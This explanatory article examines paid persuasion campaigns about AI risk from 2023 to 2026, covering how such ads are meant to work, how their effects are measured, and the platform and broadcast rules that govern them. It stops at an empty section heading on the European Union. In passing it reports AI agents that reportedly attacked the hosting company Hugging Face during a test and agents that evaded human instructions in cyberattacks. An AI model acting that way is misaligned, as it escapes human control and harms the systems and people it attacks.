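# Paid advertising and public persuasion campaigns about AI risk

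## What paid persuasion about AI risk is and how it is supposed to work

Paid persuasion about AI risk is advertising that an organisation buys to change how people think about the dangers of artificial intelligence, or about what governments should do about them. These dangers range from job loss and criminal misuse to human extinction, and campaigns differ in which they address. The buyers are advocacy groups, AI companies and political committees. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from new technologies, launched a campaign that could cost up to $8 million, according to Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*. That July Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a commercial about the "hard questions" of AI. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic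 Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, interpreted it as a hint that AI might wipe people out.

An advertiser making large media purchases like these needs to change what people think about AI risk and regulation, and then needs that change to affect how lawmakers behave. Changing public opinion does not guarantee that lawmakers will act differently.

### Paid and earned media, issue ads and election ads

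Paid media is space or time that a group buys to carry its message, such as a television spot, an online ad, a billboard or a sponsored video. Earned media is the news coverage and public discussion that a group attracts without buying the space. FLI's 2026 ads are paid media. Late in 2025, FLI gathered hundreds of prominent signatures on a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning hypothetical AI that would outstrip human abilities. The headlines it made, which Combs recalled in *Protect what's human*, were earned media. Paid media can also lead to earned media. Combs's article was a news story about the ad campaign and quoted lines from the ads, so the ads brought FLI some coverage it did not pay for.

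An issue ad is about a policy question and does not ask people to vote for or against a candidate. For example, one of FLI's 60-second films ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI". An election ad supports or opposes a candidate. AI money also goes into elections. In announcing the FLI campaign, Hardin, an opponent of the anti-regulation PACs (political action committees, which raise money to spend on elections), complained that they were spending heavily on electing candidates whom the technology industry favours. An ad from one of these PACs that urges people to vote for its candidate is an election ad even if it never mentions AI.

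Groups often buy issue ads as a form of outside lobbying, which means pressing legislators through the public. Khan, in *Interest Groups and TV Ads*, describes organised groups as choosing between this and inside lobbying, the older method of going to legislators directly. FLI's ads in North Carolina were outside lobbying. Cardinal & Pine (2026), a news site in the state, reported that the ads were meant to convince state lawmakers that time was running out to regulate the AI industry.

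### The chain from spending to policy

An advertiser who wants to change policy through the public relies on a chain of events. Money buys impressions, each of which is one showing of an ad to one person. Some viewers notice the ad, and some of those change a belief or start to care more about the issue. Some of these changes last, and some of the lasting changes reach lawmakers in a form they respond to.

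The first link is the easiest to calculate. Online and streaming ads usually sell by CPM, the price of one thousand impressions. Cardinal & Pine put FLI's budget for North Carolina at $1.2 million, across television, streaming and online ads. At an assumed average CPM of $30 (real prices vary widely with the medium and the audience), that would buy 40 million impressions.

Buyers of television ads tend to count in gross rating points, or GRPs. One GRP is a number of exposures equal to one percent of the audience in a market. North Carolina has roughly 8.5 million adults, so if we treat the state as a single market, one GRP is 85,000 exposures, and 40 million impressions come to about 470 GRPs, or an average of 4.7 exposures per adult. That average can mislead, because GRPs are the percentage of the audience reached multiplied by the average number of times each of those people sees the ad.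 So 470 GRPs could mean that 94% of adults saw the ad five times each, or that 47% saw it ten times each and the rest never saw it. Impressions can also go to people who cannot vote in the state, or repeatedly to the same heavy television viewers.

The second link, getting the viewer to watch, fails whenever an ad plays to someone who has left the room or is looking at a phone. The third link is the ad's effect on someone who has watched it, and the difficulties there are more specific to AI.

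Viewers may not follow an ad's argument. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence threatens human survival, launched a campaign called *Do not accept*, with a film and a website that lists seven "terms" AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for. On the discussion forum LessWrong, the commenter rcc (2026, in *rcc's Shortform*) objected that neither the film nor the site defines superintelligence, so newcomers might confuse it with President Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" as a label for AI. rcc also said the film shows that extinction would be terrible, which nearly everyone already believes, but never explains why superintelligence would cause it. Another commenter, Caleb Biddulph, thought the film was fine because plenty of people distrust AI companies and have heard the extinction idea before. They disagree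 about how much the audience already knows, which a test on viewers could settle, but neither had such a test.

Viewers may also understand the message but distrust the messenger. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning about extinction can double as an advertisement for how powerful the product is. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who campaigns for AI safeguards, thinks distrust hurts the other side. He told Shapira, in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, that even trillions of dollars from big technology companies would probably not move opinion much, because Americans do not trust the source. He offered this as a judgement, without a measurement behind it, and he has an interest in its being true.

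The change in opinion then has to last, because a legislature may not vote on a bill for months. In the one field experiment discussed below, the effect of the only ad that clearly moved opinion was gone within a day of the ad's last airing.

The last link requires lawmakers to learn of the change and have a reason to act on it. They may never hear about it, or they may give more weight to donors, their party or a president who wants the opposite. In AI policy, the White House has also tried to weaken local laws, as Combs noted, so a campaign could persuade a state legislature to pass a law that then has little effect.

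Since each link passes on only a fraction of what reaches it, the fractions multiply. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the North Carolina budget gets the ad to 60% of the state's 8.5 million adults at least once (5.1 million), and half of them notice it (2.55 million). If 2% of those change their minds, the ad persuades 51,000 people. A month later, half of the change has faded, leaving 25,500. If 1% of them write to a legislator, that is 255 letters, an average of 1.5 for each of the state's 170 legislators. Doubling any one fraction would double the number of letters, and if any fraction were zero, there would be none. The real fractions could be much better or worse than these, and judging a campaign is mostly a matter of estimating them.

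### Awareness, agreement, salience and action

Campaigns often report success without specifying whether they raised awareness, agreement, salience or action. Awareness means people have heard of the issue or noticed the campaign about it. Agreement means they take the advertiser's side. Salience is how much the issue matters to people when they think about politics or vote, whichever side they take. Action is what people then do, such as calling a legislator, giving money or changing their vote. A campaign can raise any one of these without changing the others.

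Most Americans agree that AI should be kept under human control, but regulating it is less salient to voters than the cost of living or the war with Iran. Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a survey published on 8 October 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Eight in 10 adults thought that the US government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. The centre's next poll, from 8 to 12 October, asked about AI alongside other priorities for the next Congress. About four in 10 registered voters put new laws regulating AI among the highest priorities, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. In the same poll, 80% put lowering the cost of living among the highest priorities and 68% put ending the war with Iran there, according to Outlook India's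 *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities*.

Salience is also hard to pin down, because the answer depends so much on how the pollster asks.

- **One choice only.** Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, Reuters/Ipsos asked registered voters for the top issue deciding their vote. The cost of living got 48%, democratic norms 26% and immigration 13%, according to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026). The AP's voter poll on election day had a similar order, with the economy first for about four in 10 and the state of democracy for about three in 10, as PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported.
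- **A rating for each issue.** In that same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% called limiting the construction of data centres for AI very important or the most important issue.
- **The voter's own words.** NDTV's *Trump, Iran, Economy* describes an Emerson poll of September that placed AI regulation among the most important factors in people's votes, and an October survey by Pew that let people name their own concerns. On Pew's open question government ethics came second to the economy with just nine percent, so AI cannot have scored more than that.

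A group can quote the rating to look successful or the open question to look neglected. For a legislator wondering whether a vote on AI could lose them their seat, the first and third questions are probably more useful.

In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), nearly seven in 10 likely voters in Georgia, including 61% of Republicans, wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. Hardin likewise claimed large majorities for regulation in all five states where FLI began advertising. If so, most viewers of an ad for regulation already agree with it, and the campaign has more room to make the issue a higher priority for them or prompt them to act than to change their minds.

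The public is less concerned about extinction than about other AI risks. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, also found that the public ranks existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe) lowest among its concerns about AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A campaign about extinction therefore has more people left to persuade, but they may be harder to persuade. An ad that makes people worry about their jobs does not necessarily convince them that AI could kill everyone.

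### How researchers measure an effect

A persuasion effect is the difference in opinion, in percentage points, between people whom researchers assign to see an ad and a control group whom they assign not to see it. If 54% of the first group and 52% of the control group favour a law, the effect is two points. Researchers assign people at random so that, with enough people, the two groups will be alike in age, party, news habits and everything else that might influence their views. Any later difference beyond what chance would produce is then due to the ad.

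The clearest example for issue ads is *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* (Kalla and Broockman 2021), which is presented as the first field experiment on whether interest groups' television ads change opinions on issues. Kalla and Broockman randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of ads about either immigration or transgender nondiscrimination, with each group serving as the control for the other. They then sent the voters surveys that appeared unrelated to the ads, since people who know what an experiment is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. To see how fast any effect faded, they also randomized whether each voter got the survey while the ads were running, one day after they stopped, or three days after.

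In a field experiment like this one, some people in the ad group never watch the ad. If only 40% watch it and the group as a whole moves by one point, the people who watched moved by about 2.5 points (one divided by 0.4). In an online survey experiment, researchers show the ad on screen and nearly everyone sees it, so effects tend to be larger than the same ad would produce at home.

Measuring a small effect requires a large sample. The Georgia poll questioned 1,000 people and had a margin of error of 3.1 points. The margin on the difference between two groups of that size is about 4.4 points, so comparing them could not reliably detect an effect of one or two points. To measure a difference to within one point when opinion is split about evenly, researchers need about 19,000 people in each group. They need fewer if they also ask people for their views beforehand and adjust for the answers.

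Advertisers often rely on cheaper evidence, and the most tempting kind is a pair of polls taken before and after the campaign. But other events between the polls can also change people's opinions. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution took its poll in October 2026, after AI companies had disclosed cyberattacks by AI agents that appeared to evade human instructions. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) pointed out that when Politico asked Americans a month earlier whether AI could destroy humanity, former and current Anthropic employees were making headlines by warning that it might. If a group had advertised in Georgia through those weeks and support for regulation had risen from 62% to 69%, it might have credited its ads with all seven points. But if support had also risen by six points among similar people who never got the ads, the ads would have been responsible for only one.

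Comparing places that got many ads with places that got few has a related flaw, because advertisers choose where to spend and their opponents respond. *How Campaign Ads Stimulate Political Interest* explains that in elections, one candidate's effort rises and falls with the rival's, so the two can cancel out and make advertising look weaker than it is. Random assignment avoids this problem and, at least in some settings, also does better than professional judgement. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, the organising group Working America used early experiments to choose which voters to talk to, and gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than with targeting based on polls, experience and intuition.

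View counts measure the first step in the chain, whether an ad was shown. An ad can be shown forty million times without changing anyone's opinion. Recall, the share of people who remember an ad, measures the second step, but it is biased because people who already care about a subject are more likely to notice and remember an ad about it. In the *"Outside Lobbying"* experiment, voters recalled the ads and remembered a fact from one of them, but three of the four ads had minimal influence on their opinions.

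## AI-risk advertising campaigns since 2023

Advertising about AI risk grew from a local radio spot in 2023 to television campaigns in several states in 2026. Most of the buyers are nonprofits that want governments to regulate AI or halt its development. An industry-backed group opposes them and wants the federal government, rather than the states, to write the rules. Spending has grown a great deal since 2023, but the buyers still publish very little about what their ads achieve.

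### Small campaigns in 2023

The Campaign for AI Safety, founded by Nik Samoylov, sought a moratorium on making AI more capable because it believed advanced AI could cause human extinction. Donations and paid subscriptions funded it. At one point in 2023 its bank account held $2,073, which Samoylov said was less than it spent in a week. It nevertheless ran a radio ad for a month on two stations in Cairns, a city in north-eastern Australia.

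Samoylov called the ad a test and asked his supporters for feedback. The lesson he reported was that a radio ad has to mention artificial intelligence several times because people tune in halfway through. But supporters who subscribe to a newsletter about extinction are poor judges of how a commuter in Cairns would react to the ad, and Samoylov does not seem to have surveyed any listeners.

His message testing was more informative. He tested billboards in a survey and published the results, then began testing narratives, which were short arguments for a moratorium that anyone could submit. He planned to turn the findings into a handbook on how to talk about extinction risk. Surveys are a cheap way to reject bad messages before paying to run them. They can show which of two billboards people find more convincing, but not how many drivers would notice either.

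People worried about AI risk disagreed at the time about whether anyone should run such ads. Some thought clumsy mass outreach could damage later efforts to influence policy. Others replied that only months remained to win a pause and that further analysis could be fatal. More than three years later, that deadline looks wrong, which weakens the case for skipping the tests. It is harder to say whether the early ads did any damage, though a radio ad in one Australian city probably reached too few people to do much harm or good.

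### Protect What's Human

The Future of Life Institute's campaign began on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI said it aimed to take the debate about AI out of Washington and Silicon Valley, and to show voters where policymakers were out of step with them. Several of the five states were considering AI laws, according to Hardin. All five were due to elect a US senator that November.

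FLI opened with two 60-second films, "Hands" and "Wisdom". Cardinal & Pine described scenes of children riding bikes and playing guitar, farmers running their hands over wheat, and carpenters cutting wood. The narrator of "Hands" says that tools have always made people faster and more capable without replacing them, and that a machine cannot take pride in a hard day's work. The narrator of "Wisdom" asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether they will be able to think for themselves. Combs reported that the narrator also says machines cannot raise children and "we should have a say".

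Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, endorsed FLI's campaign and took a prominent part in it. She had sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai, which later settled out of court, and had testified before Congress.

The risks in these films are job loss and the replacement of human relationships. None of the lines that FLI or the news reports quoted mention superintelligence or extinction, although FLI had gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence only months before. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, was blunter in his interview with Cardinal & Pine, where he spoke of risks "to the human race as a whole" and gave society a year or two to bring them under control. FLI apparently chose to focus its ads on worries that more people already share, which makes the films easier to agree with but may do little to build support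 for the ban on superintelligence.

The closing text, "Protect what's human, regulate AI", is just as broad and mentions no bill or particular rule. Aguirre himself wants outside experts to test AI systems before release, much as regulators require tests of new drugs. He gave the example of checking whether a chatbot makes users more likely to think about suicide. A broad slogan suits a campaign that covers five states, each with a different set of bills, but it also lets legislators satisfy the demand with a weak law.

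FLI's total spending is less certain than the coverage suggests. Hardin announced that FLI "could spend up to" $8 million, starting with six or seven figures in each state, but Combs wrote of an $8 million blitz and Cardinal & Pine of an $8 million campaign. The only figure for a single state is North Carolina's $1.2 million. If FLI spent the full $8 million in the five states, it spent an average of $1.7 million in each of the other four.

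The same budget buys much more advertising per adult in a less populous state. In North Carolina, $1.2 million comes to about 14 cents per adult. Maine has fewer than 1.2 million adults, so $1 million there would be close to 90 cents each, about six times as much. An evaluation could have used this difference by comparing opinion in the two states, but a randomized test would have been more reliable because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose the states itself. Streaming and online ads are well suited to randomized tests because the buyer can exclude particular households.

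FLI does not appear to have published a test of this kind or any other evaluation of the ads. On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, its head of US policy commented on the Senate results in a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman (2026), in *Statement*). Election results are weak evidence about these ads because the films did not ask anyone to vote for a candidate.

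An October poll by the polling firm Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group for strong AI regulation, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. FLI had launched its ads in Iowa and Michigan, but Ohio was not among its first five states. According to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, 65% of those surveyed in Iowa, 61% in Michigan and 60% in Ohio agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity. The five-point difference between Iowa and Ohio could easily be misread as evidence that the ads worked.

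The poll is weak evidence about the campaign's effect. If the pollsters questioned about 1,000 people in each state, the margin of error on a difference between two states is about four points, so Michigan's one-point lead could easily be chance, and Iowa's is only slightly larger than chance would often produce. Iowans may have been more worried to begin with. The poll also came eight months after the launch and asked about human survival, which the films apparently leave out. Ohio may also be a poor comparison, because Hardin described the five states as the places where the campaign was starting.

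### Do not accept

MIRI's November 2026 campaign, made with the agency Don't Panic, is about extinction and is worded far more directly than FLI's. Its premise is that AI companies have signed everyone up to terms that nobody has read. The version of *Do not accept* online in late November begins with the term "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control". Other terms are that the companies do not understand how their systems work, that they keep breaking their safety commitments, and that "this will very likely kill everyone".

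MIRI has placed evidence under each term, most of it from the news or from the companies themselves. The evidence for loss of control is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The evidence for broken commitments is that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development it could not make safe, then dropped the promise in 2026. To support the claim that nobody understands the systems, MIRI quotes Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the architecture behind today's AI, crediting the success of certain designs to "divine benevolence". Shazeer was fairly obviously joking, though the joke depends on there being no good explanation.

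Visitors to the campaign site can add their name, email address and town to a message telling AI companies that they do not accept the terms. Addressing companies is odd, because MIRI wants an urgent international pause on frontier AI development, which only governments could enforce. MIRI's own website asks people to press their representatives for the pause and to pledge to march in Washington. The march will go ahead only if 100,000 people pledge, so supporters need not fear turning up alone. Signing the message takes much less effort than either, but it also puts less pressure on legislators.

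No budget figure for the campaign has been found. On LessWrong, rcc relayed a report that MIRI planned to show the film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York City. Both are expensive ways to make a complicated argument, and a person walking past a poster has only a few seconds to read it.

The debate on LessWrong was about whether the film needs an argument at all. rcc objected that the film never explains why superintelligence would kill people. An emotional appeal works, rcc argued, when people feel bad about something and the advertiser then offers a way to stop it. In rcc's view, the MIRI film makes viewers feel bad about human extinction and calls for stopping superintelligence without linking the two, so the emotion only persuades them that extinction is bad. Viewers would have to go to the website for the rest, and rcc doubted that many would. rcc compared the film to an imagined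 ad claiming that scientists are trying to kill you, with a web address for anyone who wants the reasons.

Caleb Biddulph replied that the comparison fails because people already know the idea of AI killing humans from films like *The Terminator*, whereas a plot by scientists would seem silly. He thought people who enjoy intellectual arguments have plenty of material, and that many others respond better when the emotion comes first and the reasons later. rcc disagreed about *The Terminator*, arguing that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about their mistakes, so a killer machine seems to have little to do with the AI they know.

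The October poll partly supports each of them. Roughly six in ten likely voters in three states agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to human survival, so the idea is clearly not new to most viewers, as Biddulph supposed. But a person can agree that AI "could eventually" pose such a risk while thinking the danger is a century off. MIRI has to persuade that person that the danger is near and likely enough to justify stopping now, and an explanation seems most useful for doing so. By late November the site offered part of one, putting loss of control and the companies' ignorance of how their systems work before the claim about everyone dying. But the first thing under that claim is a list of eminent people who signed a one-sentence statement in 2023, which appeals to authority and does not explain how AI would kill anyone.

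A third commenter, Seth Herd, argued that any advertising is better than none, because people expect a serious cause to advertise and take silence as a sign that few people care. He also thought that a bare reminder of the AI problem could work now that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had been in the news. A reminder might be enough for viewers who already think AI is dangerous, but rcc's objection still applies to those who do not. MIRI could find out which group is larger by showing some people the existing film and others a version with one added sentence of explanation, then asking both what they believe and how much it matters to them. It does not seem to have published such a comparison.

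### Other campaigns for safeguards in 2026

In July 2026, Public First Action, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to build support for them among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The sum is nearly double FLI's ceiling, though the budget may cover much besides advertising.

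Targeting Republican voters makes sense if the obstacle is a Republican White House that resists regulation. In the October poll of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, 54% to 60% of Republicans already agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. About three in five said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives. The project may therefore gain more by making Republican voters care about the issue than by changing their minds.

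The group has presented its work as a fight against "Big Tech", but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* pointed out that its only disclosed donor as of early 2026 was Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. Anthropic also bought the "hard questions" television commercial that July.

The most recent safety campaign before MIRI's relied on online creators. On 3 October the group Team Human, with support from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, began asking people to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements. Creators published videos and sent their followers to the statement, and the center planned to deliver the signatures to legislators. The center put the creators' combined audience at more than 300 million subscribers, but that figure counts people more than once if they follow several creators, and it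 includes subscribers who never watched the videos.

### Build American AI

The main advertiser on the other side is Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry. Leading the Future spends on elections, while Build American AI buys issue ads for the industry's legislative agenda in Congress and the states. As a nonprofit, Build American AI does not have to name its donors. A person familiar with its plans expected it to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

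Its policy message is that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate AI. Companies do not want different rules in different states, and they fear that some states will overregulate. This overlaps with FLI's position more than the two groups' rhetoric suggests, since Aguirre also thinks a testing regime would ideally be federal. The dispute is about what should happen until Congress passes such a law. FLI would let states act in the meantime, while the industry would have them wait.

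The ads that journalists have documented best were about China and jobs. Build American AI ran ads on Google and Meta platforms asking people to give their contact details to help the US industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home." Transformer found from the platforms' data that these ads had drawn 10 to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000 by the beginning of March 2026. Build American AI described the more than 500,000 people who signed up as "grassroots" supporters. Leading the Future's leaders later put the number close to one million.

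By these figures, each thousand views cost roughly $42 to $60. If the ads brought in all of the first 500,000 names, each name cost about $1 to $1.20, and one view in every 20 to 24 led to a sign-up. That is a very high rate for online advertising, so some names may well have come from elsewhere. The sign-up rate is the most precise result any of these campaigns has produced, but it doesn't measure persuasion. People who gave their email address to beat China probably supported that goal before they saw an ad.

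A list like this can still be useful. Transformer compared it with Stand With Crypto, a group that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. Stand With Crypto graded candidates on their crypto policies and organised its members to call and write to Congress. Transformer judged that few of those members became effective organisers, but they let the industry present its demands as the wishes of ordinary voters. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, dismissed Build American AI's list as "vaporware", but a direct rival's opinion is weak evidence on its own. A fairer test would be how many people on the list contact a legislator when asked, and Build American AI does not appear to have released that number.

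It is also unclear how much of its eight-figure plan Build American AI carried out. The plan called for at least $10 million, but Leading the Future had given the group $500,000 by the end of 2025. Either other donors supplied the rest or the group spent less than planned. Some money went to social media influencers. Marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the Chinese threat, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by Wired.

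In August 2026, Build American AI launched a campaign in battleground states in response to local opposition to data centres, which house the computers AI companies need to train and run their systems (Curi, 2026, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*). That opposition was becoming a defining issue of the midterms. A week later, *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) described leading technology executives paying for ads to improve public opinion of data centres. Changing minds was harder for the industry than collecting names, because many of the people it needed already opposed them.

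### How the campaigns compare

Only the Campaign for AI Safety, which had the least money of the ad buyers, published tests of its messages. These were surveys about billboards, not measurements of ads that had run. No buyer appears to have published a controlled test of ads it ran.

| Campaign | Payer | Sum | Medium | Audience | Demand | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for AI Safety, 2023 | Small donors and subscribers | About $2,000 in the account at one point | Local radio | Listeners in Cairns, Australia | A moratorium on more capable AI | Survey tests of billboards; none found for the radio ad |
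| Protect What's Human, from February 2026 | FLI | Up to $8 million, including $1.2 million in North Carolina | Television, streaming, online | Residents of five states at launch | "Regulate AI" | None found |
| Public First Action's conservative project, from July 2026 | Public First Action | $15 million announced | Unclear | Republicans and conservatives | Support for AI safeguards | None found |
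| Team Human, from October 2026 | Team Human, with support from the Center for AI Safety | None found | Online creators' videos | The creators' followers | A global slowdown by international agreement | Subscriber totals only |
| Do not accept, from November 2026 | MIRI | None found | Film and website; cinemas and New York outdoor sites planned | General public | Sign a refusal addressed to AI companies | Sign-ups only |
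| Build American AI's sign-up ads, to March 2026 | Build American AI, with money from Leading the Future and possibly undisclosed donors | $500,000 to $600,000 | Google and Meta ads | US users of those platforms | Join a list to "beat China" | 10 to 12 million views; more than 500,000 sign-ups claimed |
| Build American AI's data-centre push, from August 2026 | Build American AI | None found | Advertising, including online | Battleground states | Support for data centres | None found |

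Opponents of the safety groups have sometimes attributed more influence to them than the evidence supports. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative public feelings about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Sacks has since launched an AI super PAC of his own, so he benefits if people believe that rich donors paid to create hostility to AI. His phrase also covers much more than advertising, including research, lobbying and influencers, and nobody has measured their combined effect.

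The claim is implausible for the ads alone. Fewer than one in ten American adults live in the five states where FLI launched its ads, and Combs noted that polls already showed growing anxiety about AI when those ads first ran.

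## Platform and broadcasting rules on political and issue ads

The television ads that FLI ran in North Carolina could not have been broadcast in Britain, and very probably not in Germany either. Both countries ban political advertising on the air, and an ad that demands a new law is likely to count as political. In the United States, almost any outlet may carry such an ad, but the outlet's owner may refuse it. The rules can also depend on an ad's wording, such as whether it names a senator or asks for a law.

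### Online platforms in the United States

Under *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, allows ads about a candidate, an election or a "social issue" only if the advertiser first completes an authorisation process. The ad must also carry a "Paid for by" line naming whoever is responsible for it. Harbath and Schiff (2019) reported in *Updates to Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics in the US* that American advertisers had to prove their identity and location and provide contact details and, usually, a tax or election-commission number for the organisation.

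Meta has ten social-issue categories for American ads, including crime, guns, health and immigration, according to Care2, a company that helps charities recruit supporters. AI is not one of them, but Meta's general definition of a social issue covers heavily debated topics that relate to "existing or proposed legislation", which easily includes AI regulation. An ad about job losses could also fall under the economy, and one about China under security and foreign policy.

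Meta's practice supports this reading. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* found more than 150 Facebook ads warning against AI regulation from the American Edge Project, which Meta funds. Transformer took the group's spending, $150,000 to $190,000, from Meta's public Ad Library. Meta publishes spending for political and issue ads but not for ordinary commercial ads in the United States, so it evidently treated these as issue ads.

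Ads that mention AI risk without calling for a law are harder to classify. Femia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, contrasted two of Meta's own examples. An ad about how to address systemic racism needs authorisation, but an ad for books on the subject does not. By that logic, MIRI could probably advertise its leaders' 2025 book on superintelligence as an ordinary product. The exemption is unreliable, though. Femia also described how Meta removed a paid post by a training school for abortion doulas under its social-issues policy, even though the school was selling a service.

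Two other Meta rules affect AI campaigns. Advertisers must disclose photorealistic footage of invented events if they made it with third-party AI tools, so the rule would apply to a film that used such tools to show a realistic AI disaster. Meta can also block new issue ads around elections. In 2024 it blocked them in the United States until the end of 7 November, two days after the vote, but let ads that were already active continue (Shrimanker 2024, *Upcoming 2024 Restriction Period for US ads about social issues*). A group that wants to advertise around an election is safer getting its ads approved early.

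Google applies special rules only to election ads. Its *Political content* policy defines these in the United States as ads that feature a federal or state officeholder or candidate, a party, or a state ballot measure that has qualified for the ballot. A YouTube spot that calls for a ban on superintelligence and names nobody can run as an ordinary ad. Adding "Tell Senator Smith to vote yes" makes it an election ad because it now features an officeholder. The buyer must then be verified by Google and disclose who paid for the ad, and may target people only by location, age, gender and the content around the ad.

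Those targeting limits are awkward for outside lobbying, since naming a legislator is the most direct way to pressure one. They also make the ad harder to test, because the buyer cannot upload a random list of people to show it to. The buyer would have to randomise whole towns or districts instead, and detecting the same effect that way usually takes a much larger campaign.

X does allow uploaded lists. Its *Political Content* policy permits ads for or against legislation in the United States if the buyer is certified and based in the country. An ad that only raises awareness may instead come under X's *Cause-based advertising policy*, which exempts campaigns aimed solely at Americans from its restrictions. That policy states X's belief that advertising "should not be used to drive" legislative outcomes, yet X sells ads for that purpose under *Political Content*.

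TikTok and LinkedIn do not accept policy ads. TikTok's *Politics, Governments, and Elections* bans paid advocacy for or against policy proposals, including paid posts by creators. LinkedIn bans ads for or against a law or regulation and ads "exploiting a sensitive political issue", even those without a political agenda, according to the text in ConductAtlas' *Political Advertising Global Prohibition*.

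### American broadcasters and public transport

American television and radio stations may refuse issue ads. In *CBS v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), the Supreme Court held that neither the First Amendment nor the Communications Act obliges broadcasters to sell time for comment on public issues. The Washington radio station WTOP had refused to sell one-minute spots to one of the groups in the case, an association of business executives opposed to the Vietnam War. CBS later used this freedom to refuse an ad by the liberal group MoveOn for the 2004 Super Bowl.

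The Communications Act gives candidates rights that advocacy groups and super PACs don't have. Stations must give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime and must offer equal opportunities to a candidate's rivals. They may not censor a candidate's ad. In the 60 days before a general election, they must also charge candidates the lowest rate that any advertiser pays for the same kind of slot. In October of an election year, a station short of slots may displace an AI-policy ad or charge far more for it. FLI launched its campaign in February, when it had less competition from candidates.

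Stations cannot censor candidates' ads, so the law protects them from defamation claims over those ads, but not over issue ads. A station's lawyers therefore have good reason to demand evidence before it airs a claim that a named AI company has broken its promises, which is roughly what MIRI's campaign alleges.

Public transport is more restrictive. In *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974), the Supreme Court let a city refuse political ads on its transit vehicles while accepting commercial ones. Washington's transit authority closed its trains, buses and stations to issue ads in 2015. In 2024, a federal judge blocked its ban on ads about issues with "varying opinions" because the wording was too unclear to apply consistently, but the authority had a separate guideline against ads meant to influence public policy. New York's transit authority also banned mainly political messages in 2015.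 If it applied that ban strictly, MIRI's planned outdoor advertising in New York would have to go on privately owned sites.

### Britain

The Communications Act 2003 bans political advertising on British television and radio. Its definition of "political" extends beyond elections to ads that aim to change the law or government policy, in Britain or abroad, and ads that aim to influence opinion on a matter of public controversy. The ban also covers any ad from an organisation whose aims are mainly political, whatever the ad is about. A group that exists to secure a ban on superintelligence might therefore be unable to advertise even a documentary.

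Animal Defenders International, an animal welfare group, challenged the ban after the body that clears television ads refused its commercial in 2005. The commercial compared a chained girl in a cage with a chimpanzee. The group lost in the House of Lords in 2008 and, by nine votes to eight, in the European Court of Human Rights in 2013. The majority accepted that the ban protected public debate from domination by wealthy groups, and noted that the group could still use posters, print, the internet and radio or television programmes. Some of the dissenting judges doubted that broadcasting deserved special treatment when the internet was becoming just as influential.

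The ban affects arguments about AI unevenly. An AI company can advertise its chatbot on British television if the commercials avoid political questions, but its critics cannot buy airtime to argue that governments should restrict the technology. The ban also stops the company from buying ads against regulation, and on the sums announced so far, the AI industry has more money for such ads than most of its opponents.

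### The European Union

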